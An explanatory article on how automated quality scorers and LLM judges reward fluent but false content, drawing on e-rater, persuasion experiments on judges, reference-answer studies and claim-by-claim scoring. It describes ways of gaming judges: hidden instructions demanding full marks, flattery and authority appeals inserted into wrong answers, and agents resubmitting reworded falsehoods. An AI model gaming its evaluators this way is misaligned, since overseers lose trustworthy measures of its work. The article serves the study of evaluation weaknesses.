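# How automated quality scores respond to plausible but false content

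## What automated quality scores measure and why false text can score well

An automated evaluator is a program that assigns content a quality score, or an accept-or-reject verdict, without a person deciding each case. Testing organisations use these programs to evaluate essays, AI developers use them on their own models' answers, and online platforms use them on posts. Most compute the score from features of the text or from readers' reactions to it. Those features often do not include whether the text is true, because a program cannot determine that from the text alone, as it can a word count or a misplaced comma.

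An early public dispute about false text scoring well concerned e-rater, an essay-scoring engine that the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL exams, began using in 1999. E-rater used properties such as grammar, vocabulary, organisation and length to predict the mark a human reader would give. Les Perelman, a former director of undergraduate writing at MIT, told the New York Times in 2012 that it did not check facts, so a student could date the War of 1812 to 1945 without losing marks. An essay in which Perelman blamed the price of college on lavishly paid teaching assistants received the top score of 6.

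In 2014 Perelman and a group of students built BABEL, the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, which turned a few keywords into grammatical, ornate and meaningless paragraphs. E-rater scored these highly too. Aoife Cahill, Martin Chodorow and Michael Flor replied for ETS in 2018 with a detector that flagged BABEL essays as unsuitable for machine scoring. The detector addressed meaningless text, not factual errors. If a coherent essay dated the War of 1812 to 1945, its sentences would still make sense and only the date would be wrong.

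### Scores, proxies and thresholds

E-rater measured proxies, which are quantities that stand in for what we care about, as a wide vocabulary stands in for good writing. Proxies work because they usually correlate with their target. In an ordinary exam, students with larger vocabularies also tend to argue better. This correlation holds across the group, so any one essay can use a wide vocabulary and still be inaccurate.

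Many newer evaluators are LLM judges, large language models prompted to grade or compare texts written by people or by other models. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes their general form. The judge receives the text, a criterion such as relevance or accuracy, and an instruction to score one text alone, compare two, or rank a list. The user may also supply a reference answer, which is known to be correct. The judge returns a score, ranking or label, sometimes with an explanation or suggestions for improvement. Without a reference answer or a way to look things up, the judge has only the text and what it retained from training, which may be very little for an obscure or very recent claim.

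Measurement theory, a framework from the social sciences, distinguishes two kinds of error in such scores. Random errors make a score unreliable, so the same item might get a 5 today and an 8 tomorrow. Systematic errors make it invalid, meaning that it measures something other than the intended quality. A judge can be perfectly reliable and still give the same false essay 9 out of 10 on every run. Chehbouni and colleagues criticize researchers for mostly studying the consistency of LLM judges and neglecting their validity. They also point to evidence that these judges conflate distinct criteria, such as fluency and relevance, so the score for one partly reflects the other. If fluency affects accuracy scores in the same way, a well-written false text will score higher on accuracy because it reads well.

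Some evaluators output a soft label, which is a probability between 0 and 1 that an item is good, rather than a yes or no. The simulation framework SWARM, discussed in a later section, scores its agents' interactions this way. A soft label is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the items scored 0.8 are in fact good. A mark of 8 out of 10 from an LLM judge does not by itself mean that an item has an 80% chance of being good. To convert such marks into probabilities, someone has to collect past items whose truth is known and check what share of those marked 8 were good.

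An evaluator can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell true submissions from false ones. If 90% of submissions are true, an evaluator that gives every submission 0.9 without reading it is perfectly calibrated, because its average score matches the fraction that are true.

The acceptance threshold is the lowest score at which an item is published, paid for or allowed. If the soft label is calibrated, an operator can derive the threshold from how much harm mistakes do. Suppose publishing a falsehood does four times as much harm as publishing a truth does good. Publishing then does more good than harm on average only when the probability of truth exceeds 4/5, so the threshold should be 0.8. This threshold also caps the expected share of bad items among those accepted at 20%, because calibration means every accepted item has at least an 80% chance of being good.

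### Plausible falsehood and its neighbours

Plausible but false content reads as competent and credible, but its central claims are untrue or unsupported. It is easy to confuse with other things that fool automated evaluators but require different defences.

Gibberish of the BABEL kind can score well with a program that measures surface features, but any attentive reader notices it within a sentence or two. A program can also detect it by checking whether the words in a paragraph are related, since those in a BABEL paragraph mostly aren't. This check doesn't detect a false essay that is coherent.

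Hidden instructions are a different kind of attack. An author might put a line in white type on a white page telling an LLM judge to award full marks. This exploits the judge's tendency to follow instructions anywhere in its input, and doesn't depend on the merits of the surrounding text, which may be true. An operator can try to remove the hidden text or train the judge to ignore it, but neither measure helps against visible false claims that contain no instructions.

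Honest error is harder to separate from calculated falsehood, because both can produce the same sentence. They differ in how that sentence came to be submitted. A careful author who gets a date wrong did not choose it for its chances of passing, and such mistakes occur at a fairly steady rate. A fabricator, or a program that generates many candidates and keeps those that score well, submits falsehoods because they pass. A model trained on approval may produce convincing falsehoods without aiming to deceive anyone, but its training has still favoured whatever the evaluator misses.

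Polish is probably a worse guide to truth now than it was when ETS built e-rater. Writing a fluent, well-organised piece on a technical subject used to take much of the same effort as learning the subject, so fluency was some evidence of knowledge. With a language model, people can now produce fluent text with almost no effort, whether or not they know the subject. Checking the claims still requires something outside the text, such as a reference answer, a source, a repeated experiment or a proof checker, and that has not become easier at the same rate.

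### Human raters and fluency

Developers usually justify LLM judges by showing that the judges' scores correlate with those of human raters on a standard set of texts. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that the human scores are good enough to justify the judges. In SummEval, a widely used collection of rated news summaries, the original annotators compared five summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5. Later studies used the same data but had LLM judges score items singly or in pairs, on scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, and one study didn't define fluency. Correlations can also look better than they are when the human raters were unsure what to answer.

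Fluency sways people too, so even careful human ratings are a doubtful standard. *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, Radboud University's digest of its research on the subject, reports that the university's communication scientists found that users rate an eloquent AI system that shares incorrect information just as highly as a curt one that gives correct answers. The more natural reading of this tie is that errors reduced a chatbot's credibility and good delivery made up for the loss, since users who liked eloquence and ignored accuracy would have rated the eloquent system higher. Such ratings are therefore a poor proxy for truth, because a developer can raise them by improving either accuracy or style, and style is usually easier to improve.

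*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment with a similar result. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant submitted one prompt from a prepared pool and received incorrect information in either a more or a less conversational style. Those who got the more conversational version were more likely to find the information credible, and this held for blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

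Liao and Sundar also varied participants' chance to check the answers. Some saw only a small icon warning of possible errors, some had to click a verification button before going on, some could choose whether to click one, and some got nothing. Trust fell only among people who clicked; the warning icon alone did not lower it. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked. People who choose to check may already be more suspicious, so the difference between clickers and non-clickers in that group probably overstates the button's effect. Because every answer in the experiment was wrong, it also cannot show whether a chatty manner would have raised ratings of true answers by as much.

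Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) compared true and false cases directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about with a language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory, and in the main set-up the prompt allowed it to lie. The models could substantially raise or lower average belief in the theory, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants whose model argued for the conspiracy rated it as more informative and collaborative, and came away with more trust in AI. A platform that scored those conversations by user feedback would have ranked the misleading ones higher.

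In the same experiments, however, arguing against a conspiracy produced more of the large changes in belief than arguing for it, and a later correction reversed the effect of the false case. Debunking conversations also considerably improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, while misleading ones had little effect on them. An instruction to provide only accurate information made the case for the conspiracy far less persuasive, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to make it. False material did best on the ratings people gave straight after the conversation, which are the easiest measure for a platform to collect.

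### When the submitters change

Suppose an imperfect but decent evaluator accepts 90% of true items and 20% of plausible false ones. The 20% is its false-acceptance rate. The share of accepted items that are false depends on both rates and on who submits the items.

| Submissions | True items accepted | False items accepted | False share of accepted items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 true, 100 false | 810 | 20 | 2.4% |
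| 1,000 true, 9,000 false | 900 | 1,800 | 67% |

Both rows use the same evaluator. In the first, 20 of the 830 accepted items are false, which would satisfy most operators. In the second, 1,800 of the 2,700 accepted items are false. Yet the usual summary of performance, the share of all items correctly accepted or rejected, falls only from 89% to 81%.

To bring the false share back to 2.4% with the second crowd, while still accepting 90% of true items, the operator would need to cut the false-acceptance rate from 20% to about 0.25%. The rate must fall by a factor of 81 because the ratio of true to false items has changed from 9:1 to 1:9.

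The same factor of 81 also throws off calibration. If a soft label was calibrated on the first crowd, and only the mix of true and false items has changed, not how each kind looks, then by Bayes' rule the new odds that an item is true are the old odds divided by 81. A score of 0.8, which used to mean odds of 4 to 1 that the item was true, now means odds of 4 to 81, a probability of just under 5%. If an operator kept the threshold at 0.8, expecting at most one published item in five to be false, about nineteen in twenty of the items published at that score could be false.

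The operator can recalibrate the evaluator, given a fresh sample of submissions and someone able to establish which of them are true. Recalibration corrects the score attached to each item, but it doesn't make the evaluator any better at telling items apart. An item would now need an old score of about 0.997 to earn a recalibrated 0.8. Many honest submissions will fall short of that, so they will receive lower scores because dishonest authors have joined the pool.

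The false items themselves may also change. The 20% false-acceptance rate came from testing the evaluator on one set of false items, and new submitters may write better ones. If theirs pass 90% of the time, as often as true items do, acceptance gives no information about whether an item is true, and the false share among accepted items equals the false share among submissions. An operator can detect a change in the mix of true and false submissions by checking a random sample, but detecting a change in the false-acceptance rate requires checking how often the evaluator accepts current false items.

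The mix of submitters might change because fabrication can pay better than honest work. Suppose a platform pays per accepted item, and its evaluator accepts 90% of true items and 20% of plausible false ones. If a true item takes a 40-hour week to produce and a false one takes an hour, an honest author can expect 0.9 acceptances a week and a fabricator 8. The fabricator earns almost nine times as much, even though the evaluator accepts true items far more often. An AI agent (a system that acts over many steps, here by submitting content) can produce a false item in seconds.

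### Retries

So far each falsehood has had one chance. An agent can rephrase the same false claim and submit it again. If each variant independently has a 20% chance of acceptance, all ten of them fail with probability 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.107. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

If an evaluator accepts false submissions 20% of the time and each attempt is independent, a falsehood submitted ten times has an 89% chance of being accepted at least once. A much stricter evaluator only raises the number of attempts needed. At a 2% acceptance rate, the chance is about 18% after ten attempts and about 87% after a hundred.

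Retries also increase the share of submissions that are false. If the 100 falsehoods in the first row of the table each arrive in ten variants while the 900 true items arrive once, the evaluator accepts about 200 false submissions and 810 true ones. About a fifth of the accepted items are then false, even though the number of fabricators on the platform hasn't grown.

The 89% figure assumes that the variants pass or fail independently, and real variants are unlikely to be fully independent. If the evaluator responds only to the underlying claim, the ten variants all pass or all fail, and the chance of success stays at 20%. An intermediate case is perhaps more realistic. Suppose a quarter of falsehoods lie in areas where the evaluator is weak and pass 80% of the time, while the evaluator always catches the rest. The average pass rate is still 20%, but the chance that at least one of ten variants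 of a randomly chosen falsehood passes is only about 25%. The agent therefore gains far more by moving to another claim than by rewording one the evaluator can check.

Dependence between attempts can also favour the agent. An agent that learns from each rejection and drops whatever seems to have caused it may do better than 89%. If the judge's output is partly random, the agent may get a different verdict by resubmitting the same text. To counter these strategies, the operator can limit attempts, withhold the reasons for rejections, and recognise reworded claims and apply the earlier verdict to them. Reusing verdicts gives every version of a claim the same result, but it would also preserve the evaluator's mistakes, including its rejections of true claims.

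### Goodhart's law

These examples illustrate Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide to its target once people or programs optimise for the measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to break down once the authorities tried to use them to guide policy. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms that the law covers.

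In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, a score is quality plus noise, so choosing the highest-scoring items favors high noise as well as high quality, even if nobody cheats. If quality and noise are independent and follow bell curves with equal spread, an item that scores ten points above average is, on average, only five points above average in quality.

The extremal variant concerns scores outside the range in which anyone checked the proxy. Longer essays may be better among those that students write in half an hour, but this is not evidence about the quality of a forty-page essay.

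In the causal variant, the proxy correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, good writers use rare words, but teaching students to use rare words will raise their scores without improving their arguments.

The adversarial variant requires someone with their own aims who knows, or can find out, what the evaluator rewards. BABEL is an example, because Perelman and the students built it around what they understood of scoring engines. The agent that submits ten variants is another, though it needs less knowledge than they had, since it only has to see which of its submissions are accepted.

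## Language-model judges shown wrong answers that read well

Researchers can test whether an LLM judge rewards presentation by having it grade an answer with a known error before and after they change something other than the error. They might add a line of flattery, label the answer as an expert's work, or show the judge a reference answer they had previously withheld. Because the answer is equally wrong each time, any difference in the average score comes from the change, apart from random variation between runs.

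The score a judge gives without flattery also matters. A judge that gives a wrong solution 4 out of 5 with or without flattery is unaffected by the flattery but still overrates the solution.

### Persuasive sentences in wrong solutions

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, ran this test on 14 judges, made up of four OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini) and ten open models from the Qwen and Llama families. The questions came from six standard mathematics test sets (MATH, MathQA, MMLU, AMC, GSM8k and SVAMP) and ranged from elementary arithmetic to college-level problems. AMC supplied 40 questions and each of the others up to 100. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a solution with a deliberate mistake in the calculation, logic or notation, and human annotators checked that the reasoning was coherent enough to follow. The judges scored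 each solution from 0 to 5 for correctness.

The researchers then inserted one of seven kinds of persuasion, with five wordings for each:

- Consistency: the judge has supported this kind of reasoning in the past.
- Majority: about 93% of people agree with the solution.
- Flattery: the judge has the expertise to recognise a good method.
- Reciprocity: the author worked hard and trusts the judge to reflect that.
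- Pity: the solution may have limitations, but the author faced difficult circumstances.
- Authority: a mathematics expert has validated the solution.
- Identity: a model that values logic will naturally agree with the solution.

An expert's approval would be some evidence if it were real, but a judge that can follow the solution has no need of it.

The paper gives full results for four judges, with 24 judge-benchmark pairs for each technique. Reciprocity raised the average score in 23 pairs, consistency in 22, and pity in only 7. Most increases were small. Where scores rose, the average increase ranged from 0.9% for pity to 3.6% for consistency. The abstract's figure of 8% matches the largest single increase, when consistency raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on AMC from 3.88 to 4.19.

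Those averages leave out every case where persuasion failed, so they overstate the typical effect. GPT-4o's score rose in only 14 of its 42 combinations of technique and benchmark, and across all 42 it fell by about 0.7% on average. Claims of majority support lowered its scores on every benchmark, by 2.6% to 6.5%.

The scores given without persuasion are more worrying than the changes persuasion caused. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the wrong solutions averages between 3.9 and 4.4 out of 5, and GPT-4o gave them averages between 2.6 and 3.3. Some of this partial credit is fair, since a solution with one mistake can be mostly right. But with either judge, an operator who set the acceptance threshold at 3 would probably have accepted many wrong solutions.

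Combining techniques had a larger effect. Consistency and identity together raised the scores from Qwen 2.5 14B by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the benchmark. The largest increase was about a third of a point, enough to change the outcome only for solutions already close to the threshold.

Larger models were not reliably more resistant to persuasion. It raised the scores given by Llama 3.1 70B more often than those given by the 8B version, and those given by GPT-4o more often than those given by GPT-4o mini. When Hwang and colleagues told Qwen 2.5 14B to ignore attempts at persuasion, appeals to consistency and pity had less effect, but appeals to identity and reciprocity still worked. Asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to make the inflation worse, because the judge often included the persuasive sentences in its justification. The newest judge in the study dates from April 2025, so the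 results may not hold for current models.

A label attached to an answer can influence a judge more than the answer's text. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges pairs of answers to factual questions, labelled one as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, and then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it carried the newer date, and its explanations never mentioned the date. Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations, and its choices still shifted by 32 points. A recent date can be fair evidence on a scientific question, but an operator reading GPT-4o's explanations could not have told that the date had played a part. The judges in this study are older models, and each comparison used only 100 pairs.

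### Grading without a reference answer

Having a correct answer to compare with usually affects a judge's verdicts much more than persuasion does. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to give wrong answers too much credit when they had no reference answer. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts in some settings. The researchers checked a subset of the changes against human annotations and found that they generally agreed.

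*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, November 2026) measured the effect on a current model. It used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a certain class of cell, with true answers computed from 45,441 device records. Six question-answering systems, all built on the open model Qwen3-14B, produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were right. Three judges graded them, first with only the question and answer, then with the passages the system had retrieved, then with the computed answer. The table gives the false-acceptance rates.

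| Judge | Question and answer only | With retrieved passages | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.7% | 30.1% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.0% | 25.6% | 17.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, did far better than the two small open models, but without the reference it still rejected 30.7% of the right answers and accepted 11.1% of the wrong ones. Because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about four to one, about 38% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Giving it the passages lowered that share only to about 34%. The judge saw at most eight passages per question, which is too few to determine a median taken over hundreds of papers.

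Opus 5.5 judged one of the six systems much less reliably than the averages suggest. That system queried the database directly and was the most accurate of the six, with 52.6% of its answers right. Without a reference answer, the judge accepted 46.6% of the system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that searched text. The database errors included taking a mean instead of a median and using a filter that mixed two kinds of alloy. Such mistakes produce a precise figure that looks like any other. The judge accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers when it could also read the queries and their results, and 0.8% when it had the reference answer.

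The Qwen judges did worst on answers written from memory, without search. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of the wrong ones and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%. Both ranked the system that produced these answers first of the six, although only 4.2% of its answers were right. Familiarity may have contributed, since Qwen3-14B had written all the answers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reviews evidence that judges favour their own output and, more generally, familiar text.

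*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) proposes a simple model of what a judge does without a reference: it works out its own answer and accepts the submission if the two match. Suppose the question has *k* possible answers, the judge finds the right one with probability *c*, and its mistakes fall evenly on the others, independently of the submission. It then accepts a right answer with probability *c* and a wrong one with probability

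(1 − *c*) / (*k* − 1).

Under this model, a judge can grade answers only to questions it can answer itself. With four options and *c* = 0.7, it accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. With *c* = 0.25, which is guessing, it accepts 25% of each, so its verdict doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

However, the model probably doesn't describe the Qwen judges. For a question with a very large number of possible answers, the formula gives a near-zero chance of accepting a wrong answer, so a judge that could not work out the solar-cell figures should have rejected nearly everything. The Qwen judges accepted about half of the wrong answers. A judge with no firm answer of its own probably decides by whether the text looks like a good answer. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) is consistent with this explanation. Its 12 judges gave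 scores that bunched near the top of the scale, because most responses look strong in isolation.

The assumption that a judge's mistakes are independent of those in the answers it grades can also fail. If a misconception is common in training text, the judge may have learned it too, and will accept the false answer because it would have given the same one.

Even small language models can, on average, tell correct answers from wrong ones without a reference answer. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, asked four small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) to rate the truthfulness of known-correct and known-wrong answers from 1 to 5. Without a reference, correct answers averaged 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32. When the models were also shown the correct answer, the averages moved to 4.90 and 1.60, which doubled the gap.

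A judge's reliability also depends on the kind of fault. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* that judges without references were less reliable on problems with financial advice than on overt harms such as violence. Bad financial advice can read exactly like good advice, so it is usually harder to spot in the text than violence.

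### When the reference contradicts what the judge learned

A reference answer helps only if the judge uses it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. For example, the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon might be replaced with a fellow goalkeeper, such as Jens Lehmann, or with an unrelated person drawn at random from the same dataset. Judges then graded answers that matched the original reference and answers that matched the new one. The instructions defined a correct answer as one that agreed with the reference supplied, so a judge that followed them would grade as accurately after the swap as before.

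Most of the 13 judges did not reliably follow a reference answer that had been replaced with a wrong one. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% with random replacements and from 99.1% to 77.1% with plausible ones. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.0% to 36.2% with random replacements. The judges usually erred by rejecting an answer that matched the new reference. When Lee and colleagues instead used a wrong answer that the judge itself had given as the reference, the drop almost disappeared. Evidently the judges could compare an answer with a reference, but failed when the reference conflicted with what they had learned in training. The drops were also smaller for facts that change quickly, which the judges probably learned less firmly in training.

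Newer models did better, and GPT-5 lost only 2.3 percentage points on SciQ with random replacements. Reasoning before answering also seems to help, since the version of Qwen3-30B trained to do so lost 13.8 points while the ordinary version lost 49.3. Size alone did not help. A stronger instruction to follow the reference cut GPT-4o's loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66.2.

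Since the replacement references were false, a judge that ignored them was in a sense right, and the same habit could protect authors from mistakes in an answer key. The habit is worrying when a reference is correct but is newer than the judge's training or contradicts a common belief. A judge like GPT-4o might then reject a true answer because it is surprising. Like accepting a falsehood, this error favours familiar claims over accurate ones.

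### Sources, summaries and other people's opinions

Many tasks have no single right answer to use as a reference, though there may be a source to check against. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) on seven public datasets, varying only what the judge could see.

In one example, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages, one of which gave a price range per square foot, but it answered that they did not contain enough information to say. Declining to guess is often the right thing to do, and a judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge could also see the passages, it flagged the error.

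Kumar and colleagues measured the balanced accuracy of three judges on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone, so guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Opus 4.8 cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but using it did not make up for a missing source.

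When the researchers added a check for whether an answer contradicts itself, the share of errors found fell from 65% to 30%, although false alarms fell too. The wrong answers were internally consistent but contradicted their sources.

Judges without sources can also be too strict. On sentences from news summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash without the article flagged 93% of the false sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 31% of the correct ones. The prompt listed types of defect and asked the judge to find them, which probably explains why it flagged so many sentences without the article, while other judges, asked for a grade, were so lenient.

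When many answers would be acceptable, giving the judge a reference answer as well as the source can undo much of the benefit of the source. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 31% of correct sentences when it had the article alone, and 70% when it also had a correct, human-written summary. A good summary leaves things out, and the judge seems to have treated whatever the reference omitted as unsupported. On questions with one right answer, the reference helped. Balanced accuracy was 0.919 with a reference, 0.852 with background material and 0.645 with neither.

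The relevance of the material given to the judge matters more than the amount. With only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, the judge kept 98% of its ability to find errors, though it raised a few more false alarms. An unrelated document of the same length increased false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

A judge's mistakes can also make later drafts worse. On a test of following instructions, two models' drafts met 84% of the requirements. After the models revised them using comments from a judge that had not seen the instructions, the drafts met 70%. When the models revised without comments, their drafts met 87%.

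Kumar and colleagues recorded numerical predictions before their runs, and only 32 of the 81 they tested passed. There is stronger evidence for the benefit of seeing the source than for the theory behind those predictions, since the benefit appeared in all eleven parts of the dataset of labelled claims.

A judge might also see other people's opinions, particularly when it grades a discussion among several AI agents. In the August 2026 experiment by Guerra and colleagues, an AI agent answered a question, read the views of six named people, and answered again. Judges rated the truthfulness of the same final answer with and without seeing those views. The four open judges rated answers to questions from three benchmarks, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini rated answers from one of these, TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

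On TruthfulQA, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when all six people were right and lower ratings when all six were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite, and Qwen2.5-7B's ratings barely changed. Contrast may explain the opposite pattern, since a mediocre answer looks better next to six wrong ones. The agents endorsed the false claim more often after reading six wrong opinions, with the measured rate rising from 14.2% to 32.6%. For four of the six judges, seeing the wrong opinions tended to raise the ratings of answers that those same opinions had made worse, so such a judge would understate the damage.

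### What agreement with people shows

LLM judges usually agree with people on ordinary answers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites the early finding that strong judges matched human preferences on general chat tasks more than 80% of the time. In Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), *Reliability without Validity*, 21 judges from nine providers were tested on MT-Bench, a widely used set of chat answers. They matched expert raters on 79% to 85% of comparisons, excluding those the experts called ties.

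Results in law are similar. *GANDR* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.846 between a judge's scores for 120 legal answers and the ratings of two research collaborators. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge and human raters who all had the official answer agreed on 88.3% of legal answers. The judge passed only about 3% of the answers that people marked wrong, and in most disagreements it was too strict. Human grading is slow and expensive, so a judge that agrees this closely with people is good enough for many purposes.

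Agreement on an ordinary sample doesn't show that a judge can detect falsehood, partly because most answers in the sample are not plausible falsehoods. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, describes judges that passed more than 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of wrong ones. If 95% of outputs were correct, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would give the right verdict about 92% of the time while passing three out of four wrong outputs.

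Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the judge just described, chance agreement is about 90%, so its kappa is only about 0.21.

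Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had raw agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.51. Correcting for chance explains only part of that difference. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about a third, so 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the difference probably comes from ties, which the raw figure excludes and the kappa figure appears to include.

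MT-Bench also measures which answer people prefer, which may not be the more accurate one. JudgeBench, another benchmark in the study, has 350 items labelled for objective correctness, and the judges differ far more on it. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have kappas of 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench, but 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench, where Claude Opus 4.6 reaches 0.875. Newer models are better at this task, even though Norman and colleagues turned off built-in reasoning in several of them. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so choosing a judge by its agreement with human preferences could mean choosing one that is poor at recognising correct answers.

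A judge's consistency is weak evidence of its accuracy. When Norman and colleagues repeated their test, Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts each time, with a reliability of 0.992. But when they showed it each pair of answers in both orders, it favored one position, choosing the answer there about 69% of the time. An unbiased judge would do so half the time. Qwen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.289 on JudgeBench.

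LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 errors that a specialised grading model made on a health benchmark. Three LLM judges repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. AICET likewise found that majority voting helped only slightly, and proposed letting a minority of the judges veto an output.

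A better check is to give the judge fluent answers that are known to be wrong. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, does this by submitting a reference solution written for a different case. The solution is expert legal writing that answers the wrong question, so a judge that gives it a high mark is grading the style.

### Scoring claim by claim

The main remedy for overrating a fluent answer is to stop grading it as a whole. In claim-by-claim scoring, a program splits the answer into short factual statements, checks each against a source, and computes

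score = supported claims / all claims.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) describes FActScore, a well-known method of this kind that its developers built around biographies. Scoring this way removes much of the advantage of good style, since a flattering sentence contains no factual claim about the subject. It also shows the operator which statement failed.

The weakness is that every claim counts equally. Suppose someone asks whether a pregnant woman can take lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and receives this answer:

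1. Lisinopril belongs to a class of drugs called ACE inhibitors.
2. It lowers blood pressure.
3. Patients usually take it once a day.
4. American regulators approved it in the 1980s.
5. It is safe throughout pregnancy.

The first four claims are true. The fifth is false and dangerous, because ACE inhibitors can injure or kill a fetus. The answer scores 4/5, or 0.8. Adding fifteen more true facts about the drug would raise the score to 19/20, or 0.95, without making the answer safer. An author can therefore help a falsehood get accepted by surrounding it with true statements that are easy to check.

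Errors in checking make the problem worse. When given the source, the judges in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* had a balanced accuracy of about 0.785 on individual claims and wrongly flagged about 15% of supported ones. These figures imply that they missed about 28% of unsupported claims. If a judge's errors are independent across claims, an operator can expect the following results from three possible acceptance rules.

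| Rule for accepting a five-claim answer | All five claims true | Four true, conclusion false |
|---|---|---|
| At least four claims pass (score of 0.8 or more) | 84% accepted | 63% accepted |
| All five claims pass | 44% accepted | 15% accepted |
| The conclusion passes | 85% accepted | 28% accepted |

A threshold of 0.8 hardly separates the two answers. Requiring every claim to pass stops most of the dangerous answers but also rejects more than half of the true ones, and that share grows as answers get longer. Checking only the conclusion works best here, although it misses mistakes elsewhere in the answer.

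An operator could also give the conclusion more weight. If it counts four times as much as each other claim, the lisinopril answer scores 4/8, or 0.5, when every claim is checked correctly. Someone then has to decide which claim is the conclusion. If an LLM judge decides, an author may be able to phrase the important claim so that it looks like a detail.

Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors. "The drug is safe for adults who are not pregnant" is true, but it becomes false if a program shortens it to "the drug is safe". A source can also be wrong about a claim it supports, or leave out a claim that is true.

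The checker can be a small program, such as the one Kumar and colleagues used to test whether one statement follows from another. On answers based on retrieved passages, it found about as many errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, with a quarter fewer false alarms, but it was barely better than guessing on summaries that reworded their source.

Claim-by-claim scoring is worse at catching answers that mislead without making a false claim. In a hypothetical town with 900 vaccinated and 100 unvaccinated residents, an outbreak sends 18 of the vaccinated and 10 of the unvaccinated to hospital. An answer to the question of whether the vaccine works makes three claims: most of the hospital patients had been vaccinated, they outnumbered the unvaccinated patients by 18 to 10, and vaccinated people can still become seriously ill. All three are true, so the answer scores 1.0. A reader would probably conclude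 that the vaccine is useless, even though 10% of unvaccinated residents went to hospital, compared with 2% of vaccinated residents.

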